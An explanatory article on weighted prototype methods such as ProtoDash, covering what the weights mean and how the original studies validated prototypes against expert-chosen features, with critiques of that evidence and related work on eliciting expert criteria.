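# Checking weighted prototypes against the features domain experts consider important

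## What are weighted prototypes, and what do their weights mean?

Explanation by example means showing people real cases to help them understand a dataset or a machine-learning model's behaviour. A bank might explain a refusal by showing the applicant a few earlier applicants whom its model treated the same way. A retailer that wants to understand its most loyal shoppers might read ten customer records instead of a million.

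*Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), sorts such examples into several kinds by their relation to the model and to the case under study. Similar examples are the cases nearest to the one in question. Counterfactuals are the nearest cases on which the model gives a different answer, and influential instances are the training cases that most shaped the model. A prototype is a real example that represents a whole group of examples, and a handful of prototypes together should give a fair picture of the group. Because prototypes are real, they avoid the impossible values that averages can produce, such as a customer with 3.4 visits.

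*Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) argues for using prototypes with tabular data (data in rows and columns), where most explanations are still importance scores for single features. Part of the argument is psychological and draws on Rosch's theory of categories, which holds that people sort things by comparing them with a typical member and seldom by checking them against a boundary. The paper also distinguishes entire exemplars, which are complete rows of the table, from prototypical parts, which are ranges on a few features (for example, an income between $15,000 and $25,000 together with a debt above $5,000). The prototypes discussed here are complete rows.

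Some selection methods give each prototype a weight, a non-negative number that indicates how much of the group that prototype represents. The best-known is ProtoDash, which Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*. ProtoDash picks prototypes from a source group of examples to represent a target group. Often the two groups are the same, and the prototypes summarise a single dataset. They can also differ, as when an analyst looks among a shop's ordinary customers for the people who best represent its loyalty-card holders.

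### Measuring how well prototypes represent a group

A method for choosing prototypes needs a measure of how similar two examples are. A kernel provides this measure. It is a function that takes two examples and returns a similarity score. Gurumoorthy and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel in all their experiments. Its score is 1 for two identical examples and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A setting called the kernel width controls how fast the score falls, and so how close two examples must be to count as similar.

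The kernel compares single examples, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses it to compare groups. Suppose a rule assigns a number to every example, and we average those numbers within each of two groups. MMD is the largest difference between the two averages that any rule in a family defined by the kernel can produce. The size of the rules is capped, because otherwise multiplying a rule's numbers by a large constant would inflate the difference. An MMD of zero means that every rule in the family gives the two groups the same average.

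Nobody has to search through all those rules, because the square of the MMD reduces to sums of similarities. For a target group and a set of weighted prototypes it has three parts:

squared MMD = (average similarity within the target group) − 2 × (weighted similarity between prototypes and target group) + (weighted similarity among the prototypes)

The choice of prototypes has no effect on the first part. Gurumoorthy and colleagues drop it, halve the rest and flip the sign, which turns a distance to make small into a score to make large:

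l(w) = w·μ − ½ w·Kw, with every weight w ≥ 0

Here w is a list of weights, one for each example in the source group. Nearly all of them are zero, and the examples with a positive weight are the prototypes. The list μ gives each source example's average similarity to the members of the target group. K is a square table of the similarities between every pair of source examples. The product w·μ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of μ and adds up the results. The product w·Kw multiplies the weights of two prototypes by their similarity and adds up the results over all pairs, including each prototype paired with itself.

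The first term grows when examples that resemble the target group have large weights. The second grows when the prototypes resemble one another, and since l(w) subtracts it, ten near-copies of the same typical customer score badly. Gurumoorthy and colleagues don't allow negative weights because they think it would confuse people to see one on an example chosen to represent a group.

### How ProtoDash picks prototypes

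ProtoDash builds its set of prototypes one at a time, because finding the best possible set of, say, ten among a million customers would mean trying every combination of ten.

1. It starts with no prototypes and every weight at zero.
2. For each source example it computes a gradient, which is the rate at which l(w) would rise if that example began to receive weight. The gradient equals the example's average similarity to the target group minus the similarity that the existing prototypes already supply.
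3. It adds the example with the largest gradient.
4. It recomputes the weights of all the prototypes together, old and new, to make l(w) as large as possible without letting any weight go below zero.
5. It returns to the second step, and stops when it has the number of prototypes the analyst asked for or when another one would improve l(w) by less than a set amount.

In an example with two customers, suppose that six in ten members of the target group are just like customer 1, four in ten are just like customer 2, and the similarity between the two customers is 0.5. Customer 1's average similarity to the target group is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and customer 2's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, so μ = (0.8, 0.7).

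With no prototypes yet, the gradients are these averages, and ProtoDash picks customer 1. The best weight for customer 1 alone is the value that maximises 0.8w − ½w², which is 0.8. Customer 2's gradient is now 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3. This is above zero, so adding customer 2 improves the fit, and ProtoDash adds it to the set. It then refits both weights by solving w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0.8 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0.7, which gives w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, exactly the proportions in the target group. The squared MMD drops from 0.76 with no prototypes to 0.12 with customer 1 alone, and to zero with both.

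Suppose a third candidate, customer 3, has a similarity of 0.9 to customer 1 and 0.5 to customer 2. Customer 3's average similarity to the target group is 0.74, higher than customer 2's 0.7. But after customer 1 joins the set with weight 0.8, customer 3's gradient is only 0.74 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.02, compared with 0.3 for customer 2. ProtoDash therefore picks customer 2, who is less typical of the group than customer 3 but represents more of what customer 1 doesn't already cover.

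Gurumoorthy and colleagues also describe ProtoGreedy, a more thorough procedure that calculates how much l(w) would rise after a full refit with each remaining candidate, then selects the one that gives the largest increase. This requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each candidate, whereas ProtoDash only compares gradients. In their experiments, the two procedures gave nearly indistinguishable results, but ProtoDash was much faster.

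### What changed from equal weights

ProtoDash extends MMD-critic, a method introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). MMD-critic also looks for prototypes with a small MMD to the data, and it adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent poorly. It weights all prototypes equally, so each of ten prototypes has a weight of one tenth. In a journal-club talk on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) labels the two terms of MMD-critic's objective "relevancy" and "redundancy", and the same labels fit the two terms of l(w).

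In the two-customer case, equal weights fit almost as well as the refitted ones. The squared MMD is 0.01 with 0.5 on each customer and zero with the refitted weights. A method with equal weights can also express uneven proportions by choosing, for instance, three prototypes close to customer 1 and two close to customer 2. But it then needs five prototypes where ProtoDash needs two, which is a real drawback for a person who has to read the records.

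MMD-critic's objective is submodular, meaning that a new prototype adds less to a large set than to a small one. For objectives of this sort, greedy selection always reaches at least 63 percent of the best achievable score. But MMD-critic's objective is submodular only if the kernel meets certain conditions. The documentation page for *MMDCritic* in Xplique, a software toolkit for explaining neural networks, contains a warning about this and recommends the Gaussian kernel. ProtoDash accepts any symmetric positive definite kernel, a very broad class, but its objective is only approximately submodular. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that ProtoDash's m prototypes reach at least a fraction 1 − exp(−c₂ₘ/C̃₁) of the highest score that any m prototypes could reach, where c₂ₘ is the least curvature of l when up to 2m weights are non-zero and C̃₁ is its greatest curvature when a single weight changes.

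### Reading the weights

In the worked example, each weight is the share of the target group that a customer represents, 60 percent for customer 1 and 40 percent for customer 2. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested the same behaviour on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They kept a source group of 1,500 mixed digits fixed and changed the target group step by step, from an even mix of all ten digits to a single digit. As intended, the weights followed the make-up of the target group. When it held only one digit, ProtoDash picked that digit almost exclusively and put all the weight on it.

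Calling a weight a "share" needs some care with real data, which are less tidy than the two-customer example. ProtoDash's weights do not have to add up to one. When customer 1 was the only prototype, its weight was 0.8, because 60 percent of the group matched it fully and the other 40 percent matched it by half. Gurumoorthy and colleagues mention weights that sum to one as a possible extension. Without it, reading the weights as proportions requires dividing each by their total. A weight also depends on the other prototypes. Customer 1's weight fell from 0.8 to 0.6 when customer 2 was added, though neither customer 1 nor the target group had changed.

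*SPOT* (Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2021), a later method from the same first author, gives weights that are closer to a headcount. It replaces MMD with optimal transport, which measures the distance between two groups by how far the members of one must move to match the other. In effect, SPOT assigns each member of the target group to the most similar prototype, and a prototype's weight is the fraction of members assigned to it. For the two customers, this again gives 0.6 and 0.4. With customer 1 as the only prototype, SPOT gives a weight of 1, where ProtoDash gives 0.8. Both weights are reasonable. SPOT counts everyone who has no better representative, while ProtoDash lowers the weight because customer 1 represents some of them poorly.

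Most of the literature calls these weights "importance", which can easily mislead a reader. The word is in the title of the ProtoDash paper, and the paper's abstract describes the weights as indicative of the prototypes' importance. The 2021 paper is more exact and describes importance in summarising the target set. The arithmetic can support only that meaning, because every quantity in l(w) is a similarity between examples or an average of such similarities, and none involves a model or its predictions. A weight of 0.6 on customer 1 therefore cannot mean that customer 1 accounted for 60 percent of some decision, or that a model would behave differently if that record were removed from its training data. Influential instances are meant to identify records whose removal would change the model, and such records may get little or no weight as prototypes. For example, one odd record close to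 a model's decision boundary may shift its predictions a good deal but get little weight because it resembles hardly any other customers.

*UniPROT* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) argues that weighted prototypes are hard for people to interpret, that a heavy weight on one example can bias how people see the group, and that rare classes tend to get light weights. Its method gives every prototype the same weight and looks for the best-fitting set under that restriction. The objection about rare classes is reasonable if readers take a light weight to mean "unimportant", but a light weight on a rare class is correct if they take it to mean "few members". Equal weights can also misstate how many members each prototype represents. In the two-customer case, customer 2 would stand for half the group, including one member in ten who is really just like customer 1.

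### Summarising data and explaining a model

Since l(w) does not refer to a model, it is unclear what prototypes explain. Poché and colleagues distinguish three uses. Prototypes can describe a dataset, help explain an already trained model, or be built into a model that classifies new cases by comparing them with its prototypes. They place both MMD-critic and ProtoDash in the first category.

Other writers blur the distinction between describing data and explaining a model. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists the prototypes and criticisms of Kim and colleagues among methods that explain a model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues' own abstract states a more modest aim, helping people understand complex data distributions, and this describes the method better. Given a table of customers, the method returns the same prototypes whether the company uses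 a neural network, a hand-written rule or no model at all.

An analyst can bring a model in by feeding it the finished prototypes and looking at its predictions, which may expose weaknesses. A more thorough way is to change the similarity measure. Poché and colleagues argue that examples can explain a model only if the similarity between them takes the model into account, for instance by comparing the numbers two examples produce inside a neural network instead of their raw features. The usage example on Xplique's page takes this approach, passing each example through a trained network as far as the last convolutional layer, one of the network's internal stages, before searching for prototypes. The same selection algorithm can therefore be used to summarise data or to learn something about a model, depending on what goes into the kernel.

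Even that boundary is not entirely sharp. Kim and colleagues computed similarity between photographs of dogs from the internal numbers of a trained image-recognition network, but they used the network as a convenient way to compare pictures and were not trying to explain it. Conversely, Poché and colleagues warn that researchers have not settled how well similarity inside a network reflects how the network works.

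### Plausibility, faithfulness and feature profiles

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use two standard terms to describe explanations. "Plausibility" is how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a program that learns from human-written reasons to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that they give the model's actual reasons. Faithfulness is harder to test than plausibility. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

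For prototypes, plausibility includes agreement with what experts know about the domain. Asking an expert to read the prototypes one by one is slow, and Karolczak and Stefanowski observe that no one can take in a table row of 500 columns at a glance. A feature profile is a shortcut. To build one, the analyst picks a few expert features, which are measurable properties that domain experts consider meaningful, and computes the weighted average of the prototypes' values on each. If the prototypes are two customers who visit the shop 10 and 20 times a month, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the profile shows 14 visits. The profile check is a comparison of these averages with what the experts expect. Gurumoorthy and colleagues first carried it out on a retailer's customers.

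## What did the study that introduced the check do and find?

Gurumoorthy and colleagues do not name the retailer, a large online shop. Its records for 2015 and 2016 covered roughly 80 million customers, about 2 million of whom belonged to a loyalty programme. The team also knew of 9,878 people who were regular customers in 2015 and joined the programme in 2016.

The profile check was a small part of the study, which mainly tried to predict how much a customer spends in total. Gurumoorthy and colleagues wanted to know whether membership affects behaviour after accounting for how often people visit, where they live, how long they stay on the site, how many pages they view, and which brands, colours and finishes they like. They trained a support vector machine, a standard prediction method, on the 2016 data and tested it on what the 9,878 people had spent in 2015, before joining. They report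 the size of the prediction errors but do not estimate the effect of membership itself.

The training data always included the whole loyalty group, but the team had to choose which regular customers to add. Adding all of the roughly 78 million would have swamped the loyalty members. They used ProtoDash to choose, with the loyalty group as the target and the regular customers as the source. The team stopped at about 1.5 million prototypes because further ones improved the fit very little.

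They compared this choice with six others:

- ProtoGreedy, the slower relative of ProtoDash
- MMD-critic, which weights its prototypes equally
- k-medoids, which divides the data into clusters and takes the most central member of each
- a version of the lasso, which fits all the weights at once and pushes most of them to zero
- customers picked at random, with weights fitted in the same way as ProtoDash's
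- all the regular customers

ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy gave clearly smaller errors than the rest, and ProtoDash ran more than three times as fast as ProtoGreedy. Using all the customers worked badly, and the team thinks this is probably because the two groups differ so much in size. According to the preprint, *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017), the support vector machine also received the weights from every method that produces them. The randomly chosen customers had fitted weights too but still gave larger errors, so the choice of customers must have mattered as well as the weighting.

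This experiment is a decent test of training data because it has a measurable outcome and a range of competing methods, including a random one. The evidence about expert features is much weaker.

### A million and a half prototypes

People can read prototypes when there are few of them. AI Explainability 360's *Health and Lifestyle Survey Questions Tutorial*, a worked example for an IBM software toolkit that includes ProtoDash, summarises an American income survey of 10,175 respondents with ten prototypes. The prototype with the most weight, 18 percent of the total, is a wage earner in the top income bracket. The next, with 15 percent, is in the lowest bracket and has some income from self-employment. A social scientist can read all ten in a few minutes and notice if something looks wrong.

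At ten seconds each, reading the retailer's 1.5 million prototypes would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. An analyst could read only a sample, or only the prototypes with the largest weights, but would then miss the rest. The analyst would also have to keep in mind that some prototypes count for far more than others. A weighted average covers every prototype and counts each according to its weight.

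The drawback of averaging is that very different groups can have the same average. If the average prototype makes 20 visits a month, the group may consist of people who all visit about 20 times, or of many who visit five times and a few who visit far more often. Someone reading ten individual records would quickly see the difference.

Calling 1.5 million customers a summary of 2 million is also a stretch, since that is three prototypes for every four members. In this study, ProtoDash worked more like a method for building a comparison group, which researchers do when they cannot run an experiment and instead look for untreated people who resemble the treated ones. Gurumoorthy and colleagues draw a similar connection when they present using two different groups as a remedy for covariate shift, where the training data are distributed differently from the data of interest.

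### Frequent visitors and big spenders

The profile had two expert features, the number of visits and total spending. Gurumoorthy and colleagues found that the prototypes' weighted average number of visits was in the top 1 percent for the 78 million regular customers, and their weighted average spending was in the top 2 percent.

The result is in the expected direction. Members of a loyalty programme presumably shop often and spend a lot, so regular customers who resemble them should do the same. If the prototypes had been occasional visitors with small baskets, the check would have failed, and something would have been badly wrong with the kernel, the data or the code.

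The check would need a comparison to establish more than this, and the paper has none. Gurumoorthy and colleagues measured prediction error for every method but report the profile only for their own prototypes. The paper doesn't show whether the k-medoids customers were also in the top 1 percent for visits, or whether random customers with fitted weights would have come close. Profiling the random baseline would have taken almost no extra work, since the team had already computed it for the prediction test.

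The prototypes make up about 1.9 percent of the regular customers. Sorting those customers by spending and taking the top 1.5 million, without using a kernel, would produce a group entirely within the top 2 percent for spending, as would its average. ProtoDash may not have selected customers this way, but the reported figure can't distinguish the two procedures. The figure is also hard to interpret because a few very heavy shoppers can pull an average far above what most of a group does. The number of visits was among the attributes in the dataset, so some of the agreement may have been built in.

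The loyalty group's own averages are also missing. The prototypes were supposed to match that group, so extreme values are good only if the members' values are equally extreme. If the average member were in the top 10 percent for visits, prototypes in the top 1 percent would have been too extreme.

The AI Explainability 360 tutorial has a small example of the missing comparison. In the income survey, about five people lack savings above $5,000 for every one who has them. Of the ten prototypes, five have the answer "no" to that question, one has "yes", and four have no answer. The tutorial calls the similar spread reassuring. When the prototypes are weighted, however, the ratio is closer to seven to one, and the four with no answer carry 46 percent of the weight. The match is therefore rougher than the unweighted counts suggest, but the survey data do provide a correct ratio to compare it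 with.

It is unclear what part the experts played in the retail profile. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe visits and spending as features "that experts consider important", but they don't explain how many experts they asked, how the experts chose, or whether anyone looked at other features, such as pages viewed or time on the site. The preprint *ProtoDash* (2017) went through four versions between July 2017 and August 2019, and the first two don't contain the phrase. An early version introduces the same two percentages only as the result of "further investigation". Experts may well have picked the features from the start, but there is no sign that they wrote down what they expected before anyone computed the averages.

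The profile appears under the heading "Qualitative Evaluation". People said which features matter, and a computer did the averaging. Nobody looked at explanations and rated or used them, so the profile is not a human evaluation in the usual sense.

### Eighty-three of the top hundred

Gurumoorthy and colleagues also gave the retailer's experts a list of the 100 prototypes with the largest weights. All 100 were still regular customers in 2016, and the experts confirmed that 83 of them joined the loyalty programme in 2017. The researchers found this second result "even more reassuring".

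This is the strongest evidence in the retail study. The experts reported what the 100 customers had done, rather than judging whether their records looked typical of loyal customers, and the selection had used no data from 2017. A plausible-looking but useless set of prototypes might have passed the profile check, but it would have been unlikely to pass this one.

The year before, 9,878 of about 78 million regular customers had switched, or roughly 1.3 in 10,000. At that rate, a random list of 100 regular customers would most likely include no one who switched, and it would take about 80 such lists to expect one.

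The rate may be too low, because a programme that gained 9,878 members a year would need two centuries to reach 2 million. Either most members join another way, such as when they first register, or the 9,878 are only the switchers the team could identify. But even if a million regular customers joined every year, a random list of 100 would contain only one or two of them, so luck can't explain 83.

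A random list is a weak comparison, though, because anyone looking for future members would instead sort customers by number of visits and take the top 100. Loyalty programmes are meant for people who shop often, and frequent visitors see the invitation to join more often. The profile had also shown that the prototypes were, on average, very frequent visitors. The 100 most frequent visitors are therefore a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include it. If 80 of them joined in 2017, ProtoDash added little to sorting by visits, but if only 20 did, the combination of brands, pages, places and habits in the kernel added a lot. The 100 biggest spenders would be nearly as good a comparison.

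A comparison with the lightest prototypes would also have been informative. The list covers only 100 of the 1.5 million prototypes, and we can't infer anything about the rest from how those 100 customers behaved. If a hundred prototypes with very small weights had joined far less often than those 100, that would be good evidence that the weights carry information.

A 2017 version of the preprint already gives the number as "around 83", so the count was apparently made before the year was over and may be slightly low. The other 17 were not necessarily poor prototypes, because a prototype only has to resemble the members, and a customer can do that without ever signing up. Joining is a reasonable but imperfect measure of resemblance.

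### Ranking health questionnaires

The same paper has a second study involving an expert, which is better designed in one respect. The data came from 40 of the 43 health questionnaires that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in 2013 and 2014, on subjects such as alcohol, diet, depression and occupation. Gurumoorthy and colleagues left out the other three because of data problems. Each questionnaire is a separate dataset, but the same 5,924 people answered all 40.

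A public health expert asked for the questionnaires to be ranked by importance, so that the agency might send out fewer. The expert also asked, for any given questionnaire, which of the other 39 represents it best.

The method first chooses ten prototypes for each questionnaire, such as the ten people who best represent the answers on sleep. These ten people also filled in the questionnaire on diet, so the method can compute how well their diet answers represent everybody's, using the same score that ProtoDash maximises. Doing the same with the prototypes from every other questionnaire gives a ranking of which prototypes represent diet best. Repeating this for each questionnaire gives every questionnaire 39 ranks, one for each of the others. The average of those ranks is its overall score, and a lower average means the questionnaire is more important.

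The expert then named the ten questionnaires he thought most important, and Gurumoorthy and colleagues counted how many of them were in each method's top ten. They did this for five methods (the lasso produced no usable results), and the two they had proposed, ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy, matched his list best. Unlike the retail profile, this check compares several methods against a fixed list.

The paper plots the overlap percentages in a chart, and the text states only which methods scored higher. Any such percentage needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the same 40 items share 2.5 items on average, or 25 percent. They share four or more about one time in five, five or more about one time in 20, and six or more less than one time in 100. Each extra match adds ten percentage points, so a gap between two methods that looks large on a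 chart may reflect a difference of only one or two questionnaires. With only one expert, the study also cannot show how far a second would have agreed.

The expert and the method may also have meant different things by "important". For the method, a questionnaire is important if the people who are typical on it are also typical on the others. A public health official may care most about a questionnaire on a rare and deadly disease, which could score low on that measure. Agreement between the two lists is welcome, but a mismatch would not have shown that the prototypes were bad.

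### Matching the findings to published studies

For the second request, Gurumoorthy and colleagues looked for published research that agreed with their rankings. The prototypes that best represented the Income questionnaire came from Early Childhood, which covers the circumstances a child was born into. Those from Occupation came second. The expert said a recent study of declining social mobility supported the childhood result. The team notes that other methods gave different rankings "with no such justification".

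For that study, the paper cites a 2016 article in *The Atlantic*, "Poor at 20, Poor for Life". Judging by its title, the article is about where people stand when they start their working lives, well after early childhood. The paper's introduction goes further and claims that Early Childhood "most affects" income. The ranking cannot support this causal claim, because it measures only how well ten people chosen for their answers on one subject represent the population on another.

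The match is also weaker evidence because the rankings came before the literature search. Forty questionnaires give 1,560 ordered pairs, and many of them have been studied, so someone who searches in that order will find agreements whether or not the method works. It would be fairer for the expert to name the best-supported links in advance and then count how many each method recovers. The remark about the other methods would also be more convincing if someone had searched equally hard for studies supporting their top-ranked pairs.

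A second match has similar problems. Prototypes from the survey's demographic data ranked first for several questionnaires. Gurumoorthy and colleagues describe these questionnaires as signs of stress over health or money. Many of the prototypes with the largest weights were white Americans with no more than a two-year college degree. The team calls this highly consistent with a study of rising death rates among middle-aged white Americans, which it cites through a *New York Times* article. But white Americans without a four-year degree are a large part of the population, so one would expect to find them among prototypes chosen to be typical. The preprint's longer list of these questionnaires includes alcohol use and disability, which fit the story about stress, but also dermatology, immunisation and hepatitis, which fit it less well. The answers also contain no death rates, since only living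 people filled in the questionnaires.

The AI Explainability 360 tutorial repeats the income analysis, with mixed results. Early Childhood again comes first, with a score of −96.1 (lower is better), followed by Physical Functioning at −95.6 and Acculturation at −95.4. Occupation, which the paper calls an intuitive link, drops from second place to 25th. An expert could easily have found research to support either of the new runners-up, since poor health and recent immigration both have well-known connections with income.

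Oddly, the Income questionnaire's own prototypes rank only 28th at representing income. The reason may be that the tutorial's code selects prototypes after giving every possible answer its own column, but scores them on the raw answer codes, multiplying one person's codes by another's. In those codes, 12 is the highest income bracket, 77 means "refused" and 99 means "don't know", so a refusal is scored as an income several times higher than the top bracket. The paper's analysis used a Gaussian kernel, so this fault does not necessarily affect it, but the tutorial's ranking of Early Childhood first only weakly confirms the original result. The tutorial presents the method as a low-effort source of ideas for further study, not a substitute for rigorous experiments, and notes that no AI model is involved at any stage.

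## Which features should count as important, and who decides?

Visits and spending were an obvious choice for the retailer's feature profile, because marketers have long sorted customers by much the same measures. Direct marketers, who sell by post and choose who gets a catalogue, rely on recency, frequency and monetary value, or RFM. Fader, Hardie and Lee (2006), in *More than meets the eye*, define recency as the time of a customer's most recent purchase, frequency as the number of past purchases, and monetary value as the average amount spent per purchase. According to IBM's *RFM Analysis*, a documentation page for its statistics software, marketers expect customers who bought recently, often and for large sums to be the most likely to respond to a new offer. They consider recency the best predictor, followed by frequency and then monetary value.

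The retail profile roughly covered frequency and money but left out recency. This is a gap because a shopper who came every day for three months and then stopped has nearly as many visits as one who came twice a week all year.

The two features also overlap. Total spending is the number of purchases times the average purchase, so a profile that was high on visits was likely to be high on spending too. Average spending per visit would have been a more independent second feature.

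### Important for what?

IBM's ranking doesn't hold for every business. For *An Analytical Multiple Criteria Framework for Temporal and Dynamic Business-to-Business Customer Segmentation*, Raees, Papangelis and Khan (2026) interviewed seven experienced sales professionals at a manufacturer that sells to other companies. They used the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare features two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. The method turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one.

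Of ten features, total sales got the largest weight, 0.217. Frequency got 0.044 and recency came last with 0.028. According to the paper, companies buy different products at different intervals, often under long contracts, so the time since the last order may mean little. The weights also depend on the company's current goals.

The process includes a check for contradictions. Someone who rates sales twice as important as volume, and volume three times as important as recency, should rate sales about six times as important as recency. The sales professionals' answers had an inconsistency score of 0.038, well below the usual limit of 0.1. This only shows that their answers are consistent with each other, and they could still be wrong about the customers.

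Even within one profession, experts weight features differently depending on what they are judging. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, general practitioners in Ireland judged how severe patients' back pain was and how likely it was to disable them later. They gave mobility and current pain more weight when judging severity, and the patient's motivation more weight when judging future disability. A retailer's experts might name one set of features for people who hold a loyalty card now and another for people who will sign up next year, so asking them only which features are important is too vague.

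Managers don't use RFM (recency, frequency and monetary value) very consistently either. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes an experiment in which Fader and two co-authors showed managers customers' purchase histories. The managers' use of the three measures varied drastically with the task, such as adding customers to a mailing list or dropping them, and with how the histories were presented.

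### Inferring what experts use

The simplest way to find out which features experts consider important is to ask for a list, as the ProtoDash team did with the public health expert. A panel can also revise a draft list. For *Using judgement analysis to identify dietitians' referral prioritisation for assessment*, researchers drafted a list of six features from policy documents, case experience and published studies. Five dietitians with more than ten years' experience then debated and revised it.

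*Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes policy capturing, in which participants judge a series of invented cases whose features vary, and a regression estimates how much each feature influenced their judgements. This avoids asking people to describe their own thinking. A retailer could show its managers 50 customer records, ask how likely each customer is to be a loyalty member, and work out which features influenced the answers.

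This takes many cases, particularly when features rise and fall together, as visits and spending do. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* warns that participants may get bored before they have judged enough cases. That study also compares how closely nurses' judgements follow each feature with how well the feature predicts the actual outcome. The retailer could make the same comparison because it knows who its members are. A feature that hardly differs between members and other customers is a poor choice for the profile, even if managers give it great weight.

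### How T-FIX builds and uses its criteria

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more detailed procedures for turning expert knowledge into a test. The test scores explanations written by large language models, but testing prototypes also requires deciding what experts would consider relevant.

T-FIX has seven tasks. The two cosmology tasks are estimating properties of the universe from maps of its matter and classifying objects such as supernovae from their changing brightness. The two psychology tasks are rating the politeness of messages and naming the emotion in online comments. The three medical tasks are marking safe and unsafe areas in images of gallbladder surgery, predicting cardiac arrest, and predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The team recruited ten experts: five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology.

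An AI research tool first used published studies to draft a list of criteria for each task. The experts removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and refined the list over at least two rounds. They left about 90 percent of the draft unchanged.

That figure may mean the drafts were good, but people also tend to accept a reasonable-looking list they are given. Some faults survived the review. In later interviews, the experts on cardiac arrest objected to a definition that counted 30 as an "advanced age", and those on gallbladder surgery pointed out that one of the landmarks in the criteria isn't visible in every image. Asking experts for their own list before showing them a draft would take little effort and show how much the draft influenced them.

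Many of the criteria state a direction. One of the cosmology criteria links large, frequent voids to a lower total amount of matter, and one for sepsis links age above 65 to a higher risk. A profile check needs expectations in this form, such as "loyal customers visit more often than most", because a claim like "visits matter" is compatible with any result.

The experts in each field agreed on a final list, but the procedure does not require them to. Havaldar and colleagues kept the criteria separate and replaceable so that a user can score explanations against a particular expert's priorities. They argue that people need different things from an explanation, so a single standard won't suit everyone. The same set of prototypes may therefore pass with one expert's features and fail with another's, and a report of the check should include both results.

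Scoring an explanation takes four steps, with a language model doing the work:

1. It splits the explanation into single claims and merges repeated ones.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction. About 77 percent of claims survive.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and gives the group 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none.
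4. Each claim takes the highest score of any group it belongs to. Discarded and unrelated claims get 0, and the final score is the average over all claims.

Suppose an explanation makes four claims. Two together fully meet one criterion, a third partly meets another, and the fourth mentions a symptom that isn't in the patient's record. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.63.

The score is an average over claims, so an explanation can get full marks by meeting one criterion perfectly and ignoring the rest. A feature profile gives every listed feature a value, so a bad result on a listed feature is harder to miss.

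Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, with four styles of prompt. Scores reached 0.92 for emotion but were only 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. More elaborate prompts didn't reliably help.

The scores also had no consistent relation to whether the answers were right. With the plainest prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 classified only 3.6 percent of the astronomical objects correctly, yet its explanations scored 0.63. Evidently, an explanation can mention the right kind of evidence even when the answer is wrong. With 100 examples per task, the analysis would usually have detected a moderate correlation but could easily have missed a weak one.

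The reliability of the scores is less clear. Six of the paper's authors checked 35 explanations and rated the final scoring step 92 percent accurate, but their agreement was only moderate (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and agreed with most of the scores.

### What experts say and how they judge

A list of criteria is useful only if it describes how experts actually judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) examined this with nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals, generated from patents, on six qualities, such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and the reasons for their scores on some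 example proposals.

The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores on a total of 438 test proposals. One of their methods was model editing, which makes targeted changes inside the model. They compared three versions of this method. The first used only the expert's background, the second added the stated criteria, and the third also added the example reasoning.

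Given only the background, the edited model exactly matched 20 to 39 percent of each expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it by two percentage points for one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 31.7 to 18.3 percent. The version with criteria and reasoning also did worse than background alone for seven experts.

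Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit, so people can exercise it without being able to explain it. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. A third possibility is that a small model, edited in this way, makes poor use of long descriptions. The experiment can't rule this out because it used only one model and one editing method. The result is a good reason to check stated criteria before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

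The experts' scores were not stable either. When they re-scored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 percent of the scores were the same, and the rest had changed by one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared. All the percentages it gives are multiples of 12.5 percent, so there may have been as few as eight.

Average accuracy in reproducing each quality was 33 to 36 percent for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4 percent for innovativeness. The retail profile avoids part of this difficulty because a computer can count visits, so experts only have to judge whether visits matter and in which direction.

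### Disagreement that shared criteria don't remove

Experts can disagree even when they all use the same written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 186 physicians' judgments of whether AI answers to medical questions met a given criterion, out of 34 in total. Usually two physicians judged each case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. They marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35 percent of cases.

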